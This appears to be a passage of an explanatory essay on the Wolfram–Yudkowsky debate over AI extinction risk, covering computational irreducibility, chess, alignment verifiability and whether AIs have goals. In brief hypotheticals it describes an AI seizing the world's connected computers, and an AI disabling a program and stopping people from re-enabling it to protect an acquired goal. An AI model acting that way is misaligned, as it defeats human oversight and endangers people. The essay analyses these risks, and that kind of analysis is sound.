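| When is one technology better? | It wins in a conflict with people | No general ranking is needed. |
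| What is smart? | It outdoes people at planning, persuasion, engineering and so on | Partly. |
| What is it to want? | It keeps changing its methods until a certain outcome happens | Yes. |

According to the podcast's topic list, consciousness, ethics, truth and quantum mechanics took up most of the 58 minutes between 23:28 and 1:21:21. Answering the questions about these topics would barely change the forecast, and this period includes much of the part that frustrated Tahp.

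"What is smart?" is a harder case. Yudkowsky's sequence from spiders to humans suggests something like a single scale. If abilities always rise together, an AI far ahead of people in science will also be far ahead in strategy and deception. If Wolfram is right that they don't, an AI could be excellent at mathematics but poor at strategy and deception. The doom argument could still hold, because it requires superiority only in the abilities that decide a conflict. But "smarter than humans" would then be too vague a warning sign, and people would have to ask which abilities a particular system has.

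Removing the word "want" does not resolve the disagreement about it, and the reader who defended Wolfram on Mowshowitz's Substack thought the real dispute was here. According to this reader, Wolfram saw the subgoals that training produces as similar to his simple programs, which behave in complicated ways without aiming at anything. The reader thought Yudkowsky never answered this because he missed the point, but admitted that Wolfram had not made it very clear.

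Rule 30 is hard to predict, but it resembles the water behind the dam more than the thirsty animal at the fence. Flipping one cell changes the pattern below it, and nothing restores the pattern that would have formed. Researchers can test which of the two a trained AI resembles by blocking the route it was using and watching whether it finds another.

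## Computational irreducibility as an objection to doom, 2024 to 2026

Someone who cites computational irreducibility against the doom argument may be making any of at least three objections. The first is that irreducibility might limit what any AI can predict, and so how much power it can gain. The second is that it might limit what people can predict about AI, in which case nobody should be confident of doom. The third, which is about goals rather than predictability, is that most computations, however complex, pursue no goal, so an advanced AI need not pursue one.

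Of the three objections, Wolfram most clearly made the one about goals. The evidence for the other two is mainly the topic list from Machine Learning Street Talk. The list pairs irreducibility with "Intelligence Limitations" early on and with "Probabilistic Prediction" at 1:44:47, and a twenty-minute topic on safety and predictability in complex systems starts at 2:29:52. The two men evidently discussed limits on prediction, but we can't tell from the headings whether Wolfram used those limits to argue against confidence in doom. His closing advice that Yudkowsky firm up his calculations is at least consistent with that argument.

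Wolfram returned to computational irreducibility often. *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* describes his remarks on it as "scattered throughout". A commenter under *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* complained that he "kept going back to this over and over" although Yudkowsky's argument did not depend on it. The commenter marked the claim about Yudkowsky's argument "(not sure)" and gave no reasons for it. Whether that claim is true depends on which objection Wolfram was making.

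### What an AI cannot predict

Wolfram wrote in *Can AI Solve Science?* that irreducibility will limit people's "scientific power" whether or not they use AI. In *Stephen Wolfram On AI And Irreducible Complexity*, the blogger Malcolm Pollack reports that Wolfram told the physicist Brian Greene that even a superintelligence must face this limit. Pollack took little comfort from this and thought the limit "may mean very little" for AI's practical effects on human life.

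Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z who thinks the danger from AI is not real, put the objection more strongly. "The only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe," he says in a clip that Liron Shapira played on his show Doom Debates, in the episode *this aged well liron reacts to a16z*.

Casado is right about exact simulation of the whole universe, but an AI in a conflict with people would only need to predict the relevant things better than they do. The LessWrong commenter who had studied Wolfram's way of thinking restated irreducibility in roughly these terms, saying that how much of the world an agent can predict depends on how fast it computes.

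Rule 30 illustrates the advantage of speed even without a shortcut. Reaching row *t* takes about *t*² cell updates, so in the time one computer needs to reach row 1,000, a computer a million times faster reaches row 1,000,000. The faster computer gets only a thousand times as far, but it has computed the colors in 999,000 rows that the slower one has yet to reach.

Shapira answered the objection on Doom Debates in *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*, recorded at a weekly symposium that the journalist Claire Berlinski runs for her readers. He said that it proves too much. If irreducibility kept intelligence from conferring power, humans could not have put tigers in zoos or planned rocket flights to Mars. He argued that the universe is irreducible but still "highly engineerable" because it has enough pockets of reducibility to work with, a qualification Wolfram makes himself.

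Engineers can also change a system to make parts of it easier to predict. A dam, for example, makes the water level downstream fairly predictable, even though nobody can predict every eddy in the river.

Shapira's examples show that greater intelligence brought large advantages up to the human level, but not how much more it would bring above that level. In some fields the returns fall quickly. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, a thousandfold improvement in the measurements extends the useful forecast by only about twenty days, because a thousand is about ten doublings. If winning a conflict with humanity depended mostly on forecasts like that, a superintelligence would have less of an edge than its speed suggests. But designing weapons, finding flaws in software and persuading people don't depend on long-range weather forecasts.

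The commenter who had studied Wolfram hoped that certain networks of people who can verify each other's trustworthiness might model the world better than any single AI, and so outcompete it. Someone at Berlinski's symposium pointed out that a naked person in a tiger's cage stands little chance, and that humans rule over tigers because they cooperate. Another participant replied that the futurist Ray Kurzweil's projections put only a couple of years between a machine equal to one human and a machine equal to all of humanity. The hope also depends on AIs being worse at cooperating than people are, and irreducibility gives no reason to expect that.

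### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Chess is a good test of the objection that people cannot predict AI well enough to be confident of doom. Suppose a novice plays a strong chess engine while a spectator tries to predict the engine's moves. A spectator with a 50% chance of guessing each move correctly would get forty in a row right only about once in a trillion games. A spectator who could reliably predict the moves could play as well as the engine.

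The same spectator can easily predict who will win. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as half. A gap of 800 points gives 0.99, and the gap between a top engine and a novice is much larger.

These predictions are compatible because the engine chooses its moves according to where they lead. If the novice defends on one side of the board, the engine plays differently and still wins. Many possible games therefore end in the same result, which is a pocket of reducibility in a process whose details nobody can foresee. Shapira called this ability "outcome steering" at the symposium and used chess as his example. He said that for decades the engines had been superior only on the board, while humans remained better at "the game of the universe".

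People can be confident about the result of a process without being able to follow its steps, so irreducibility alone does not refute a forecast of extinction. The forecast still needs support of its own. A chess rating can support a prediction because it summarizes many earlier games under fixed rules, but nobody has a record of earlier conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence.

The chess example also assumes that the engine is trying to win. A machine that picked among the legal moves using random numbers from Rule 30 would be at least as hard to predict, but it would play terribly. The spectator's confidence that the engine would win came from knowing that it steers toward checkmate. Wolfram doubted that an advanced AI would steer toward anything comparable, and the chess example doesn't settle whether it would.

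### Unpredictability and assurances of safety

If irreducibility makes people less sure of doom, it should also make them less sure of safety. A developer who promises that an AI will never do something catastrophic is also making a forecast, and a demanding one, because a single exception would prove it wrong.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) puts this in mathematical terms. It defines an "alignment property" as any division of the possible behaviors of programs into safe and unsafe, with at least one behavior in each group. A "universal alignment verifier" is a procedure that can decide whether any given program's behavior is safe. Rice's theorem, a classic result about what computers can decide, shows that no such procedure exists.

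To prove this, suppose that a program that runs forever without answering counts as safe. For any program Q, a new program can run Q and, if Q finishes, do something unsafe. The new program is unsafe exactly when Q finishes. A verifier that could classify it would therefore determine whether Q finishes, which Alan Turing proved no procedure can do for every program. If running forever counts as unsafe, the same proof works with a new program that does something safe after Q finishes.

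Undecidability is a stronger limit than irreducibility. Running Rule 30 for long enough will reveal the color of any cell, but no amount of running will settle every case of Turing's halting problem. However, the theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs, and developers need to verify only the one they built. Some programs are easy to verify, such as one that prints "hello" and stops.

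*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) deals more directly with the systems developers use. It cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so known methods can become too slow to use as the network grows. The paper also describes problems with monitoring a system after release, citing a 2026 finding by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian that detectors for malicious instructions hidden in an AI agent's input did little better than chance against attacks that manipulate the context. It grants that restricted systems may still be checkable, and rules out only a general way of certifying an AI for open-ended use. A cautious developer could therefore build AI systems that do less, so that people can check them.

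*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) argues that irreducible behavior makes full alignment impossible. It therefore proposes cultivating many AI systems with different objectives, so that those that are misaligned but not hostile can hold back the dangerous ones.

An AI might be safe even if nobody can prove it, so it is a mistake to infer failure from the lack of a guarantee. The proposal might be worth trying without one, but it depends on the rival systems staying roughly in balance. Shapira told the symposium that he did not expect that balance to last. He thought a single AI that improved fast enough could seize the world's connected computers before the others reacted, and mentioned viruses that had once spread through a third of the internet.

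### Computations that pursue no goal

A reader on Mowshowitz's Substack traced the dispute to Wolfram's cellular automata, simple programs such as Rule 30, and thought the two men agreed about more than it seemed. According to the reader, both believed that a trained AI reaches its outer objective through subgoals and rules of thumb that are completely alien to people. They differed over whether such subgoals must be goal-directed, which the reader called "the dangerous part".

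Suppose that training leaves an AI with a tendency to end its files with a blank line. If this is a habit, the AI does nothing when another program deletes the blank lines. If the AI pursues blank lines as a goal, it has a reason to disable that program, and perhaps to stop people from turning the program back on. Someone who looked only at the files could not tell whether the AI had a habit or a goal.

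The reader had complained that Yudkowsky left this question unanswered and that the two men rushed it at the end. But according to the topic list, they spent 36 minutes on inner objectives, changing goals and extinction, starting at 3:19:44, so they seem to have had time for it.

Wolfram concedes more when he compares possible goals with mollusk shells, since he accepts that an AI will probably have some unintended goal. On this view, a strange goal is just another oddity in a varied world and is not lethal on average.

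But the comparison leaves out instrumental convergence, because a shell cannot do anything to get itself more beach. Tahp was not fully satisfied with that answer either. An AI that makes as many paperclips as possible is obviously lethal if it tries hard enough, but Tahp wanted an argument that also covered a request such as "design, but do not implement, a safe fusion reactor", and did not yet have one.

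The average is also the wrong measure if many people build powerful AI systems. Suppose only one goal in a hundred is lethal, and developers build a hundred systems, each with an independent goal and the ability to kill everyone. The chance that at least one has a lethal goal is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The other systems might stop it, which is the hope behind the proposal for competing AIs.

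A better reply to Wolfram is that developers select programs for how well they perform. Nearly all possible programs play chess as badly as the Rule 30 machine, but chess engines play well because their makers kept the ones that won. AI companies likewise keep the systems that get things done. An AI that gives up at the first error message is of little use for a long programming job, so training rewards finding a way around errors. This selection makes a successful AI much more likely than a random computation to steer toward outcomes.

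Shapira made a version of this argument when someone at the symposium asked about a recent Anthropic paper. The questioner said the paper suggested that AI that goes wrong will become incoherent, producing "harmless slop", and will look more like an industrial accident than an evil agent. Shapira said he was "furious" that Anthropic had published it. He said someone could build a "hot mess" of an AI, but improving intelligence means getting better at turning desired outcomes into actions, so developers will easily avoid incoherent AIs.

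Shapira is probably right that developers will try. But he was arguing from his view of what intelligence is, which cannot show how a particular AI fails. An AI could be very persistent in finishing a job and have no aim that lasts beyond it, and its oddities could remain habits like the blank lines. Shapira distinguished degrees of steering, saying that a dog will find its way around a fence but only humans search across every kind of action for one that gets them what they want. The doom argument depends on AI steering in this broad way toward something nobody intended, and success at programming jobs is only partial evidence of that.

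Another participant in the symposium brought up Wolfram by name, and Shapira responded with his reply about tigers and rockets, which didn't address the participant's point. The participant already agreed about pockets of reducibility and was suggesting that people may themselves be "closer to highly complex cellular automata" and that AI may be less of a break with the past than it seems. Berlinski asked what this had to do with the danger, and the participant admitted to not knowing.

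Wolfram, too, thinks that human brains do nothing beyond ordinary computation. If simple rules can produce people, who have goals, then the resemblance between an AI's inner workings and a cellular automaton is no evidence that the AI lacks goals.

Some philosophers have tried to connect irreducibility and agency directly. In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025), Azadi derives conditions for autonomous behavior partly from irreducibility. This would make irreducibility a source of agency and almost reverse Wolfram's objection. *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026), however, does not infer agency from computational difficulty.

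Familiar examples suggest that being hard to predict is separate from steering toward an outcome. Rule 30 is hard to predict and doesn't steer toward anything. A chess engine is also hard to predict, but it is very good at steering toward a win. A thermostat is easy to predict, and it steers the temperature of a room. An AI could therefore be computationally irreducible with or without having goals.

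### A forecast about Wolfram

A commenter under Tahp's post predicted that Wolfram would think the arguments over slowly in the following days and weeks, hoping to reassure himself that AI would not kill his four children. The commenter based this on Wolfram's remark about not processing the arguments "in real time". But the commenter thought there was a good chance Wolfram would fail to reassure himself, because he is unusually good at slow deliberation.

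The commenter gave a probability of 0.2 that within 18 months Wolfram would publicly oppose allowing ambitious frontier AI research to continue, and 0.06 that he would become more optimistic. The remaining 0.74 was for Wolfram saying nothing on the subject or staying curious and noncommittal. The commenter would have put the probability of opposition at 0.5 if Wolfram had a history of campaigning on public issues. If something forced Wolfram to choose and he had time to think, the commenter gave a probability of 0.88 that he would side with the "doomers".

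The 18 months ended around May 2026. Wolfram regularly takes public questions about the future of science and technology, and AI comes up often. In *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025), he said that language models, like humans, cannot run code in their heads but can use outside software to do so. In *Future of Science Technology QA January 2 2026 Transcript* (2026), he was still asking what words mean, and said that defining when a video counts as AI-generated was "sort of a hopeless task".

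The livestream transcribed in *Future of Science Technology QA LIVESTREAM May 15 2026 Transcript* (2026) took place almost exactly when the forecast came due. Wolfram said that AI could easily produce more scientific material but that human understanding was the bottleneck. That day he had looked at a batch of mostly AI-written work from his institute and found some of it interesting and some "useless and uninteresting and off track". He also cited irreducibility as the reason simulations cannot replace many physical experiments, applying the idea to the limits of science as he had before the debate.

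No statement has come to light, then or by early December 2026, in which Wolfram opposes frontier research or says the danger now worries him less, so the most likely of the commenter's three outcomes seems to have happened. The estimate of 0.2 could still have been reasonable, since an event with that probability fails to happen four times out of five. Wolfram may also have done the slow thinking the commenter expected without mentioning it, because in these sessions he mostly answers people's questions, and they may not have asked about this.
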